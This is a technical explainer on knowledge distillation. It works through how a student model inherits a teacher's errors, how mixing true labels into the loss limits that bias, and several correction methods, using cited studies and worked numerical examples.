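Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, work out which of the teacher's errors such a student keeps. Their model is linear regression, with a teacher trained on noisy true answers and a student trained only on the teacher's outputs for new inputs. As in the account of exaggerated confidence, the student learns strong patterns before weak ones. When training stops, it has learned some patterns well and barely started on the rest. The teacher's contribution to the student's error is then at most

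E₁ + 4δ²E₂

where E₁ is the teacher's error on the patterns the student has learned, E₂ is its error on the others, and δ is a number below one half. The student copies the first kind of error in full and shrinks the second.

For example, suppose the teacher's error has one unit on each of 100 patterns, but the correct answer depends on only the ten strongest. A student that has learned the first 20 patterns inherits 20 units from them. With δ = 0.1, the other 80 units shrink to 3.2, so the student inherits 23.2 units in total instead of 100. If it keeps training until it has learned all 100 patterns, it inherits the whole error. Wu and colleagues found in simulations that the student did best partway through training, so stopping early is part of how it filters the errors.

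Even a strong student can't learn a pattern that its teacher can't represent, no matter how much data the student has, as in Hara and Hino's model of a teacher that lacks a factor. Compared with training on true labels, this adds error equal to half the squared size of the part of the pattern that the student could otherwise have learned.

Wu and colleagues also prove that a student with enough data will beat a weak teacher, but their assumptions exclude this kind of blind spot. In the proof, both models can represent the whole answer, which depends on relatively few patterns, and the teacher is weak only because it has learned noise from a limited sample. In practice, a weak supervisor may well have both a blind spot and learned noise, and the proof guarantees an improvement only when noise is the sole problem.

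Most of the other theory that Wu and colleagues review also relies on regression or similarly simple models. Moniri and Hassani (2025) and Dong and colleagues (2025) attribute the student's success to compensating for a teacher that fitted noise because it had too little regularisation (such as a penalty on large weights). Wu and colleagues also ran experiments with pretrained image models. In one, they used a small network's estimates of people's ages from photographs to supervise a larger model. But they trained only the student's last layer in these experiments, which keeps the problem close to the linear theory.

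The jet-tagging study contains a similar case with fully trained networks. The weakest teacher, ParT, wrongly accepted one background jet in 394. The L-GATr-slim student, with about a tenth of ParT's parameters, wrongly accepted one in 425 when trained without a teacher and one in 458 when distilled from ParT. The distillation loss still included true labels, so the result doesn't show that the student could have filtered out ParT's mistakes without them.

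## What does adding a true-label loss term change?

Adding true labels to the loss pulls the student's target for each input towards the correct class. At T = 1 the strength of this pull is easy to calculate, because the two loss terms merge into one. Each is a cross-entropy, so their weighted sum is

Loss = −Σₖ mₖ ln qₖ, where mₖ = (1 − α)yₖ + αpₖ

Here yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, pₖ is the teacher's probability, and qₖ is the student's. The student trains exactly as if a single teacher had supplied the blended label m, and the gradient on each logit is qₖ − mₖ. *DisaggKD* (2026), a paper on distilling language models efficiently, writes the target in the same form, with ω in place of α.

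For the fox that the teacher mistook for a dog, the blended targets are:

| Teacher weight | Dog | Fox | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (true label only) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| α = 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| α = 1 (pure distillation) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The half-trained student gave this photograph 0.6 for fox. Pure distillation would lower its fox logit, but at α = 0.5 the gradient on that logit is zero because the true-label and distillation terms cancel. At α = 0.9 the distillation term outweighs the true-label term, and the student still learns "dog".

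### When the true class wins

Suppose the teacher gives its wrong top class a probability w and the true class a probability v. The true class comes first in the blended target when (1 − α) + αv is greater than αw, which means

α < 1 / (1 + w − v)

For the fox, w = 0.7 and v = 0.2, so the limit is 0.67. A more confident mistake, with 0.98 for dog and 0.01 for fox, lowers the limit to 0.51. A near tie, with 0.42 for dog and 0.40 for fox, raises it to 0.98. The limit can't fall below one half, since w − v is at most 1. At T = 1, giving the true labels more than half of the weight therefore puts the true class first in every target, however bad the teacher is.

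Adding a true-label loss term works only for inputs that have true labels, and it matters most for inputs the teacher didn't train on, which often have none. On the teacher's own training images, the labels mainly make the targets more confident.

### How much of the teacher's bias remains

What the student learns about snowy foxes depends on their average target. If p\* is the true share of each class among similar inputs and p is the teacher's average prediction for them, the average blended target is (1 − α)p\* + αp. Its distance from the truth is

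α(p − p\*)

A student flexible enough to match this target therefore keeps a fraction α of the teacher's systematic error. In the ridge regression example, where the true slope was 1 and the teacher had learned 0.8, a student without a penalty learns 0.9 at α = 0.5. Its slope error is half the teacher's, and its squared error is a quarter. A student that can't represent the correction gains less. For instance, if neither model receives colour as an input, the student can't learn how the true labels depend on it.

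The student's average probability for each class now also has to match the average blended target. In the earlier set of 500 dogs and 500 foxes, the teacher's probability for dog averaged 0.62, so the student's average is 0.608 at α = 0.9, 0.56 at α = 0.5 and 0.524 at α = 0.2.

The number of mistakes doesn't shrink in proportion, though. That set included 400 unclear photographs, 100 of dogs and 300 of foxes, and the teacher gave all of them 0.6 for dog. If the student can't tell them apart, it learns a probability of 0.25(1 − α) + 0.6α for dog on each. This is above one half when α is greater than about 0.71, so the student calls all 400 dogs and makes 300 mistakes. Below that value, it calls them all foxes and makes 100. Lowering α from 1 to 0.75 therefore wouldn't improve accuracy on these photographs, although it would move the student's probabilities closer to the true fraction of dogs,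 0.25.

### Why other temperatures break the single target

When the teacher loss uses another temperature, the gradient on a logit becomes

(1 − α)(qₖ − yₖ) + αT(qₖ,ᴛ − pₖ,ᴛ)

where the subscript T marks probabilities at that temperature. The student now appears twice, once at T = 1 and once at T, so no single set of target probabilities can replace the two terms. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation*, derive the difference between the gradients of the two losses. At T = 1 the student's own probabilities cancel and leave yₖ − pₖ. At other temperatures they remain, so the balance between label and teacher shifts as the student learns.

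A limit on α still exists for a student that can fit each input separately. Subtracting the gradient for the true class from the gradient for the wrong one shows that the true class wins when

α < 1 / (1 + T(wᴛ − vᴛ))

with w and v now measured at temperature T. For the fox at T = 4, the teacher's probabilities flatten to 0.43 for dog and 0.31 for fox, and the limit barely moves, from 0.67 to 0.69. For the confident mistake it drops from 0.51 to 0.37. Giving the true labels more than half of the weight is therefore a guarantee only at T = 1. In the study of particle jets, which used T = 2 and α = 0.7, the formula implies that the labels overruled the teacher only on training jets where it gave the wrong class less than about 0.7. That may help to explain why those students still copied some mistakes.

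The number of classes also matters because, at very high temperatures, T(wᴛ − vᴛ) approaches the difference between the two logits divided by the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, this value is tiny, so the true label outweighs the teacher's error at almost any α.

### The cost of using true labels

If a fox is mislabelled as a dog in the data and the teacher correctly gives it 0.90 for fox and 0.08 for dog, the blended target at α = 0.5 is 0.54 dog and 0.45 fox. Lowering the teacher's weight reduces the effect of the teacher's mistakes on the student but increases the effect of labelling mistakes.

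Even a correct label lacks the information about similar classes that soft labels carry, and the label of a blurred photograph depends partly on chance. Suppose 60% of photographs that look like a particular blurred one show foxes and 40% show dogs, and the student has learned exactly those probabilities. The student's loss on the true label is 0.51 if the photograph shows a fox and 0.92 if it shows a dog. With the true class probabilities as the target, the loss is 0.67 in both cases.

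*A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for any fixed student, the average loss varies no more from sample to sample when the targets are the true class probabilities than when they are single labels. Both averages are correct in the long run. They vary equally only if each input's class is certain or the student's loss is the same for every plausible class. In a test with two overlapping clouds of points, where the true probabilities were known, a linear student with few examples learned noticeably more from those probabilities than from single labels. With more examples, the student trained on single labels caught up.

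Real teachers don't know the true probabilities. Menon and colleagues bound the expected squared gap between the distillation loss on N inputs and the loss that the developer really wants to minimise:

expected squared gap ≤ (variance of the loss)/N + (constant × teacher's average distance from p\*)²

More inputs shrink the first part but not the second, so with a large transfer set the teacher's errors dominate. This is an upper bound and may be loose. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, however, the teacher's probabilities mattered more than its accuracy. Teacher accuracy rose steadily with depth, but beyond 14 layers the teachers' cross-entropy on test images got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate student.

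The effect of α on this trade-off can be worked out for the 400 unclear photographs. Suppose the student sees n of them with true labels, and the teacher learned from other data. The expected squared error in the student's probability for dog is

α²b² + (1 − α)²σ²/n

where b is the teacher's error and σ² is the variance of a single label, here 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The error is smallest when α = (σ²/n)/(b² + σ²/n).

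| Similar photographs with true labels | Best α if the teacher is off by 0.35 | Best α if the teacher is off by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

A good teacher's loss term should get most of the weight when true labels are few, and less as labels accumulate. The numbers would differ for a student that also learns from other groups of photographs, but the trend should be the same.

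Zhou and colleagues reach a similar account by a different method. They split the student's expected error into unavoidable noise, bias and variance, and find that the teacher loss adds bias. They assume, based on earlier experiments, that it also reduces variance, so only the bias half of the trade-off is proved. They also look at individual images, and call those on which the teacher's pull away from the true label outweighs the label's pull "regularization samples". At T = 1, this happens when the student is already more confident in the true class than the teacher is.

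On CIFAR-100 at T = 6, about 17,400 of the 50,000 training images were of this kind, and the student reached 75.1% accuracy, compared with 73.3% without distillation. With a teacher trained on deliberately softened labels, the number rose to about 24,500 and the student's accuracy fell to 74.5%, even though this teacher was more accurate than the first. Dropping the soft labels for these images altogether also lowered accuracy, so some of the teacher's restraining effect on a confident student is evidently useful.

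### True labels as a brake on repeated distillation

The clearest mathematical case for keeping some true labels comes from students that become teachers in turn. Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, study this for kernel ridge regression, which is ridge regression on a flexible set of features. Each new student has the same design, penalty and training inputs as the last. (Their α is the weight of the true labels, so it is 1 − α here.)

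In pure distillation, every round multiplies a pattern of strength d by d/(d + λ), where λ is the penalty. After enough rounds, the model predicts zero for every input. Giving the true labels any fixed share 1 − α of the training target prevents this, and the predictions instead converge to those of a ridge regression on the true labels with the larger penalty λ/(1 − α).

For the earlier example of a common group (90% of the data) and a rare one (10%), with true slopes of 1 and λ = 0.25, the formulas give these slopes:

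| Model | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| First teacher, trained on true labels | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| One round, α = 1 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| One round, α = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Endless rounds, α = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Endless rounds, α = 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.17 |

Adding true labels reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. At α = 0.5, the rare group still ends up with about 40% less than the first teacher had learned, while the common group loses less than a fifth. If the theory carries over to neural networks, adding true labels to the loss should also have lessened the collapse that Lukasik and colleagues saw on the worst classes of long-tailed CIFAR-100.

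Borup and Andersen also derive the best weight directly. Let f be the predictions of the model trained on true labels, s those of the purely distilled student and y the true values, all on a validation set. For the first round,

best α = Σ(s − f)(y − f) / Σ(s − f)²

The numerator is positive if distillation moves the predictions towards the truth. The best α is greater than 1 if distillation moves them towards the truth but not far enough, and negative if it moves them away. Estimating α this way requires one extra model per round, whereas a search requires one for each value tried. In tests with ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, the estimated weights did about as well as the best fixed weight from a search.

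The formula needs the true label y. Dang and colleagues consider a developer who has only a trained teacher and new unlabelled inputs, and who averages the predictions of the teacher and its purely distilled student. For ridge regression, the best weighted average beats the teacher for almost every choice of the two penalties. The best weight has the same form as the formula above, with the teacher in place of f. The denominator is the squared difference between the two models' outputs, which can be measured without labels, but the numerator depends on y. They prove that unlabelled data can't determine the best weight, but a small labelled sample can, without further training.

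### When the labels are worse than the teacher

In *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, Das and Sanghavi (2023) study linear regression with the same penalty for the teacher and student. They prove that raising the teacher weight α from 0 to 1 increases the student's bias and reduces the variance that comes from noisy labels. The best α rises with the noise. If the labels have no noise, the best α is negative, because the penalty has already shrunk the teacher's slopes too far and distillation would shrink them again.

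With very noisy labels, the best α is greater than 1. At α = 1.5, the blended target is 1.5 times the teacher's prediction minus half of the given label, which pushes the student away from that label. The teacher has partly fitted the label's noise, and subtracting some of the label removes part of that noise.

The experiments used image datasets in which some of the training labels were replaced with random wrong ones. The teacher and student had the same design, and only their last layer was trained. The teacher also serves as the fine-tuned model, because it learned from the same labels the student would have used. The table shows how many points of accuracy a purely distilled student gained over the teacher.

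| Wrong labels | Caltech-256 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.37 |
| 10% | +2.51 | +0.63 | +0.10 |
| 30% | +6.14 | +1.34 | +0.47 |
| 50% | +8.54 | +2.11 | +1.12 |

Ignoring the labels did not improve the student when they were clean, but when half of them were wrong, adding the true-label loss made the student worse at every weight tested. On Caltech-256, the gain rose from 2.2 points at α = 0.2 to 5.2 at α = 0.5 and 8.5 at α = 1, and peaked at about 10 points at α = 1.5.

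Das and Sanghavi also prove that, in an idealised two-class problem with one setting of the penalty, a student trained by pure distillation classifies every input correctly when between 38% and 46% of the labels are wrong. The teacher's error rate, by contrast, equals the share of wrong labels. The proof assumes that all inputs of the same class are equally similar to each other.

All of this depends on label errors averaging out. In a harder version of the test on CIFAR-100, the wrong labels always came from similar classes, such as a shark labelled as a ray. Pure distillation still gained 4.2 points with half of the labels wrong, but each of the four similar classes received only 12.5% of the labels, so the true class remained the most common. If labellers called every snowy fox a dog, the teacher would learn the mistake and the student would copy it, whatever the value of α.

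### Twenty-four teachers for one language model

Language models are a good test of these ideas because several other words would often fit as well as the one in the text. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens of educational web text. Its 24 teachers had 0.7, 1.7, 3.8 or 8 billion parameters and had trained on between 10 billion and 300 billion tokens. For each teacher, they tried α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They used T = 1 throughout, so the blended target describes the training exactly. The baseline was the same student trained at α = 0 on the same data in the same order.

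Their main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy on new text, where lower is better. The baseline scored 12.17. A positive number in this table is the percentage by which distillation lowered perplexity.

| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's training tokens | Best α | Change at the best α | Change at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 10 billion | 0.2 | −2.9% | −68.7% |
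| 0.7 billion | 300 billion | 0.2 | +0.9% | −7.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 50 billion | 0.4 | +1.0% | −5.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 300 billion | 0.6 | +3.3% | +1.6% |
| 3.8 billion | 300 billion | 0.8 | +4.3% | +3.6% |
| 8 billion | 300 billion | 0.8 | +4.0% | +3.9% |

At the best α, 19 of the 24 teachers improved the student's perplexity, compared with only 10 in pure distillation. The best α rose from 0.2 for weak teachers to 0.8 for strong ones, as the bias-variance account predicts, because a better teacher adds less bias.

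The first row shows how completely a student can inherit its teacher's limits. The student was more than twice the teacher's size and trained on five times as much text, but its perplexity was about 20.5, only slightly better than the teacher's 21.2. That is 68.7% above the baseline of 12.17, which the student would have reached with the same training on true labels.

The third row shows a teacher of the same size as the student, trained on the same amount of data. Such a teacher has learned nothing that the student couldn't learn from the true labels, and distilling from its outputs alone hurt the student's performance. Mixing its outputs with the true labels helped, probably because its probabilities were less noisy than single-word labels.

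For the strongest teachers, the true-label term made little difference. The differences of a few tenths of a percent are hard to interpret, because Lu and Liu picked the best of six values on the same measure they report. On average accuracy across 15 multiple-choice benchmarks, α = 1 was best for the two 8-billion-parameter teachers trained on 80 billion and 100 billion tokens. When the same model was trained on 300 billion tokens, the best α on the benchmarks fell to 0.8 and the student's gain shrank from 3.9% to 2.8%. The benchmark results are noisier than the perplexities, but they suggest that a better teacher shouldn't always get more weight.

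### Which words gain and which lose

Lu and Liu then looked at individual tokens, using four teachers each trained on 50 billion tokens. They counted a model as correct if the actual next token was among its top ten predictions, and sorted the tokens by whether the baseline and the teacher were each correct.

| Correct model | Share of tokens | Change in the student's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Both | about 68% | about 0% |
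| Teacher only | 2–5% | 30–40% better |
| Baseline only | 2–4% | 55–65% worse |
| Neither | about 23% | about 10% better |

They conclude that distillation helps where the teacher provides new information and hurts where it misleads the student, and that a true-label term is useful because it limits this harm. The strongest teacher had 4.9% "teacher only" tokens, compared with 2.3% for the weakest.

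The losses look larger than the gains mostly because both are given as percentages. In cross-entropy, a 35% fall and a 60% rise are nearly the same size (0.43 and 0.47). The number of tokens in each group matters more. By the same arithmetic, the tokens that neither model predicted contribute roughly as much to the improvement as the "teacher only" tokens, because there are so many of them. The teacher's new correct answers may therefore explain only about half of the gain.

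The 55–65% figure probably also overstates the harm. The study sorted the tokens using a single baseline model, so the "baseline only" group includes some that this model got right by luck. A second baseline trained from different random weights would also do worse on that group, even without a teacher. Sorting the tokens this way would also exaggerate the gains on the "teacher only" group. Training a second baseline would show how much of each figure is due to distillation.

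Lu and Liu also sorted tokens by how uncertain the baseline was, which doesn't depend on which model was right. Every teacher at its best α helped most on the uncertain tokens, improving results by about 4–12% on the hardest and at most 1% on the easiest. They take this as evidence that the teacher transfers knowledge and doesn't merely make the student more cautious. We would expect the same pattern from the variance argument, since a single true label is least informative where many words could come next. With a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and α = 1, the student got worse at every level of difficulty.

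### Why some developers drop the true labels

Several developers of language models choose to use pure distillation. The best-known example is Minitron, a family of models from the chip maker NVIDIA. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) prune a trained model with 15 billion parameters by removing its least important parts. The pruned model is the student, and the original is the teacher.

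Their general formula for the loss includes a true-label term, but NVIDIA's follow-up, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), lists using only the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's outputs as the best practice from that work. *Nemotron-H* (2025) used only this loss, at a temperature of 1, to train a 47-billion-parameter student pruned from a 56-billion-parameter teacher, and *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) also used it alone for a smaller model. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which compresses a Polish language model, leaves out the true labels, citing earlier findings that the teacher's outputs are enough when pruning removes a moderate number of layers.

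The 8-billion-parameter Minitron scored 63.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, after retraining on 94 billion tokens. Its teacher scored 66.6%. An older NVIDIA model of similar size, trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens, scored 54.7%. Comparing the two smaller models doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the labels, because they also differed in their starting weights and training data.

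Minitron differs from most students in Lu and Liu's experiment in two ways. The first is that its teacher had trained on 8 trillion tokens, about 85 times as many as the student would see, so the teacher's probabilities already summarised far more true labels than the student's own text could supply. In the bias-variance formula, the teacher's error is then small and the labels are comparatively noisy, so the best α is close to 1. In Lu and Liu's study, teachers trained on at most six times as much data as their students, and pure distillation from the strongest teachers was already almost as good as the best mixture.

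The other difference is that a pruned student starts with most of what it knows already in its weights, and retraining mainly repairs the damage from pruning. In a short run of 1.8 billion tokens by Muralidharan and colleagues, the KL divergence from the teacher fell to between 0.37 and 0.49 for pruned students, but only to 2.34 for a model of the same size that started from random weights. Cross-entropy on the true next tokens was about 2.1 for the pruned students and 3.95 for the randomly initialized model. When the aim is to restore a good model, matching the teacher is nearly the same goal as predicting the true tokens. The student still has no way to correct the teacher's remaining mistakes, but most of them were already in its weights before retraining.

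The case for dropping the labels completely is weaker than the case for distillation. *Nemotron-H* and *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* justify their choice with earlier evidence that distillation beats conventional training after pruning. That evidence compares α = 1 with α = 0, so it doesn't show whether a mix such as α = 0.9 would do better than either. Practice also varies. *SlimQwen* (2026), which prunes and distils the Qwen models, tested several losses that kept the true next tokens alongside the teacher's outputs.

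The effect of adding a true-label loss term may depend on what the student is for. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026), which used the same α-weighted loss, found that distillation benefited reasoning more than factual recall. True labels could plausibly help with facts, because the text itself is the student's only source for a name or date that the teacher never learned.

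## How else can true labels correct a biased teacher?

A single teacher weight α gives the teacher the same influence on foxes as on dogs, even if the teacher is reliable only on dogs. It also can't correct the teacher's errors on photographs that have no true label. Other methods use true labels to find the teacher's errors. Some need only a few hundred or a few thousand extra labels, and in language-model reasoning the correct final answer to each question may be enough.

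### A separate teacher weight for each class

After finding that distillation could lower accuracy on the hardest classes, Lukasik and colleagues proposed AdaAlpha, which gives every class its own teacher weight. They take held-out images whose true class is k and average the teacher's margin on them, defined here as its probability for class k minus its mean probability for the other classes. A negative average counts as zero. With L classes, the formula simplifies to

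αₖ = max(0, (L·p̄ₖ − 1)/(L − 1))

where p̄ₖ is the teacher's average probability for class k on those images. With 100 classes, an average of 0.80 gives a weight of 0.80, and an average of 0.05 gives 0.04. The weight is therefore almost equal to the teacher's average probability for the right answer. Lukasik and colleagues describe a zero weight as the case where the teacher is wrong on average, but a teacher with 100 classes could misclassify nearly every fox and still keep a small weight. That does little harm, because at a weight of 0.04 the true label supplies 96% of the target.

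AdaAlpha needs a true label for every training image, since the label determines which weight applies. It also needs held-out images, because a large teacher classifies nearly all its own training images correctly. For balanced datasets, Lukasik and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data, trained a preliminary teacher on the rest and measured its margins on the held-out part. For the long-tailed CIFAR datasets, they held out 20 images per class, or half the class if it had 40 or fewer. The rarest class in long-tailed CIFAR-100 has five training images, so its weight depends on two or three held-out images.

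A related method, AdaMargin, uses the same weights to change the student's loss. For an image labelled k, the loss becomes

ln(1 + Σⱼ (αⱼ/αₖ) exp(zⱼ − zₖ))

where the sum covers the other classes. Without the ratio αⱼ/αₖ, this is the ordinary cross-entropy. If the weight is 0.8 for dogs and 0.2 for foxes, the ratio is 4 on a fox photograph. The student must then raise its fox logit by a further ln 4 = 1.39 to offset the extra penalty for confusing the fox with a dog.

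The table shows accuracy in per cent when teacher and student had the same design.

| Dataset | Classes | Fine-tuned | Distilled | AdaAlpha | AdaMargin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | All | 73.31 | 75.24 | 75.43 | 75.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ten worst | 52.12 | 54.65 | 56.42 | 56.62 |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100 | All | 43.22 | 45.39 | 48.57 | Training failed |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100 | Ten worst | 2.33 | 0.87 | 4.20 | Training failed |
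| ImageNet | All | 76.38 | 76.35 | 76.57 | 76.36 |
| ImageNet | Ten worst | 23.64 | 22.02 | 23.22 | 23.20 |

On long-tailed CIFAR-100, AdaAlpha more than reversed the damage, raising the number of correct answers on the ten worst classes from nine to about 42. On ImageNet, it recovered most of the accuracy the worst classes had lost through distillation but left them slightly below the fine-tuned model. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, it didn't help the 100 worst classes. Their accuracy was 1.08%, compared with 1.10% for ordinary distillation and 1.39% for the fine-tuned model.

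Some of the gain on long-tailed CIFAR-100 may come simply from using true labels. The distilled students in the CIFAR rows learned only from the teacher, and Lukasik and colleagues don't report a student there with one well-chosen α for all classes. On the balanced CIFAR-100, shuffling the weights among the classes lowered accuracy on the ten worst from 56.6% to 53.1%, so it matters which class gets which weight. But a much simpler rule, dropping the teacher's outputs for the hardest tenth of the classes, reached 55.8%, and the difference from 56.6% is within the variation between runs.

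AdaMargin's training diverged on long-tailed CIFAR-100 and long-tailed ImageNet. Lukasik and colleagues suspect that estimating weights from so few images caused this. AdaMargin's formula is sensitive to errors in these estimates because it divides by αₖ. If the estimate for a rare class drops from 0.04 to 0.01, AdaAlpha's target hardly changes, but AdaMargin's ratio quadruples.

### Fitting the teacher to the student's errors

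AdaAlpha reduces the influence of a biased teacher but doesn't change how anyone uses its outputs. In the residual-as-teacher method of Yamamoto and Wainwright, the teacher predicts the student's errors instead of the answers. The method needs a labelled dataset and a set of unlabelled inputs of the kind the student will face. Each round has four steps:

1. The student makes predictions on the labelled inputs, and subtracting the true answers gives its errors.
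2. The developer trains a new model of the teacher's type to predict those errors from the inputs.
3. This model estimates the student's errors on the unlabelled inputs, and the developer subtracts a fraction of each estimate from the student's prediction.
4. The student trains to match the corrected predictions.

For a classifier, the error on class k is qₖ − yₖ, the same as the gradient in ordinary training on true labels.

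The earlier ridge regression example shows why this helps. The true slope was 1, and the teacher's penalty shrank every slope it learned to 80% of its correct size. Suppose the student starts with a slope of 0, has no penalty of its own, and corrects its slope by the teacher's full estimate of the error in each round. In the first round, the slope is too low by 1, the teacher estimates 0.8, and the student moves to 0.8, where direct imitation would stop. In the second round, the slope is too low by 0.2, the teacher estimates 0.16, and the student reaches 0.96. After a third round, it reaches 0.992. The teacher is as biased as before, but its bias applies only to the remaining error, which gets smaller each round.

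The procedure resembles boosting, which adds up many small models, each fitted to the errors of the sum so far. Unlike a boosted model, which grows with every round, the student stays the same size.

Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that the difference between their method and direct imitation can be as large as possible. In their theorem, the teacher and student both use kernel ridge regression. The teacher has a fixed penalty λ, the true function has a size of at most R, and the n labels have noise of variance σ². The kernel breaks functions into patterns from strong to weak, and the strength of the j-th pattern falls like j^(−2a) on the labelled inputs and j^(−2b) on the unlabelled ones. The average squared error of the residual method is then at most a constant times

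R² (σ²/(nR²))^(2b/(2a+1))

If a = b = 1, the exponent is 2/3, so eight times as many labels cut this bound to a quarter. For direct imitation, there is always some true function on which the error stays above a fixed fraction of R², however many labels the teacher has, even if the student uses the best penalty for that function. The theorem also shows that, with equally many labelled and unlabelled inputs and enough of both, no method can achieve a better rate than the residual method.

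The theorem shows that such problems exist by constructing a kernel and inputs with these properties, so it doesn't cover every kernel or dataset. It also assumes that the student can represent the true function and that the teacher uses the same kernel, so the teacher's only fault is that it shrinks everything too much. The student's penalty must also suit the noise, the size of the true function and the teacher's penalty, which a developer would have to estimate.

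The comparison is also with direct imitation, not with the fine-tuned model. When the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same source, a student trained on the true labels with a well-chosen penalty reaches the same rate without a teacher. A developer who can retrain the teacher every round could often lower the teacher's penalty instead. The method makes most sense when the teacher's bias is hard to remove, for instance because it comes from the type of model.

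This method can't repair every bias. If the teacher's inputs lack colour, for example, the student keeps any errors that depend on colour alone. A small teacher that receives all the inputs is less of a problem, because each round trains a new teacher that can use its limited capacity on different errors. More practically, a developer who has only a finished teacher, such as a commercial language model behind an interface, can't retrain it.

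Yamamoto and Wainwright tested the residual method on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart. The student was a linear classifier using 40 features from a pretrained network. The teachers were small networks with only 4 or 16 units in their first layer, which made them biased. The labelled images were clean, but the student had to classify pixelated or distorted ones. Direct imitation did slightly better on cross-entropy when the distortion was mild, and the residual method did better as the distortion increased. On pixelated images, the residual method beat direct imitation for both teachers. With elastic blur, its advantage was much larger for the 4-unit teacher. These results are averages over 100 random splits of the data, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance. The researchers did not report accuracy.

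### Giving unreliable labels less weight

For inputs that only the teacher has labelled, Iliopoulos, Kontonis and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples*, multiply the student's loss by

w = 1/(1 + e(d − 1))

Here e is the probability that the teacher's label is wrong, and the distortion d is the student's loss on that wrong label divided by its loss on the true one. Averaging over the cases where the teacher is right and wrong, the expected loss on the teacher's label is the true loss multiplied by (1 − e) + ed, or 1 + e(d − 1). Dividing by this factor, as the formula does, recovers the true loss.

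Suppose the student gives a photograph a probability of 0.6 for fox and 0.3 for dog, and the teacher mislabels this kind of fox as a dog 30% of the time. The losses are 0.51 for fox and 1.20 for dog, so d is 2.36 and the weight is 0.71.

Without a true label, the developer knows neither e nor d. Iliopoulos and colleagues estimate them from a validation set, usually 2,000 labelled images that the teacher hasn't trained on. For each unlabelled image, they find about 22 validation images on which the teacher and the student were about as confident as they are on that image. They then calculate the image's weight from the teacher's error rate and the average distortion on those validation images.

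The gains were consistent but small. On CIFAR-10, weighting raised the student's accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 points, for example from 68.3% to 69.0% when the teacher had trained on 7,500 labelled images. The gains were 0.1 to 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 and about 0.16 points on ImageNet.

Giving the 2,000 validation labels to the teacher might have helped more than using them to set weights, unless the developer needed a validation set anyway. When the teacher had 10,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images instead of 7,500, the student improved by 4.2 points without any weighting. Even going from 15,000 to 17,500 added 1.1 points. Iliopoulos and colleagues also tried using only 500 validation images and recalculating the weights after every epoch, which usually improved the student further.

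Iliopoulos and colleagues name inaccurate weights as the method's main limitation. Confidence is a poor way to detect mistakes that the teacher makes with high confidence. If the teacher labels snowy foxes as dogs with the same confidence it assigns to real dogs, the foxes will get a high weight, because the teacher will have labeled most validation images with similar confidence correctly. Another problem arises when the student already agrees with the teacher's wrong label, because d is then below 1 and the formula gives a weight above 1. They cap the weight at 1 to avoid reinforcing the mistake, but the wrong label still gets full weight.

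Even an accurate weight can't change the teacher's label from "dog" to "fox". It makes the value of the loss correct on average, but in these experiments the weight stays fixed while the student trains. The gradient on a fox labelled "dog" therefore still raises the dog logit, though by less.

### Correcting the target itself

If an input has a true label, Dao, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference*, use it for a loss correction. In their experiments, the student matches the logarithms of the teacher's probabilities by minimising the squared difference. The corrected target for class k is

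ln pₖ + γₖ(yₖ − pₖ)

where γₖ sets the strength of the correction. Setting it to 1/pₖ removes the teacher's error to a first approximation, because the average of yₖ over similar inputs is the true probability of the class.

Of the 400 unclear photographs, 25% show dogs, but the teacher gives each a dog probability of 0.6. The average corrected target is ln 0.6 + (0.25 − 0.6)/0.6 = −1.09 for dog and ln 0.4 + (0.75 − 0.4)/0.4 = −0.04 for fox. The softmax of these targets gives dog a probability of 0.26, close to the true share of 0.25. A plain mixture with α = 0.5 would give 0.425.

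The full correction is unstable when the teacher gives a class a very small probability. If it gives fox 0.01 and the true label is fox, the correction adds 0.99/0.01 = 99 to the target. Dao and colleagues therefore choose a strength that balances the remaining bias against this variance:

γₖ = c/(pₖ(c + (yₖ − pₖ)²))

The developer sets c. At c = 0 the student only imitates the teacher, and as c grows the correction approaches full strength. With c = 0.1, the fox's correction drops from 99 to 9.2. However, the formula weakens the correction most when the label contradicts the teacher most. In a test on CIFAR-10, intermediate values of c improved accuracy, but large values made training unstable and accuracy fell sharply.

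The correction depends on yₖ − pₖ. If the teacher has memorised its training data, this difference is close to zero on those inputs, even if the teacher makes many mistakes on new ones. Cross-fitting solves this problem by giving every input a target from a teacher that never trained on it. The developer divides the labelled data into several equal parts, then, for each part, trains a teacher on all the other parts and uses it to label that part. The student then trains on the whole dataset.

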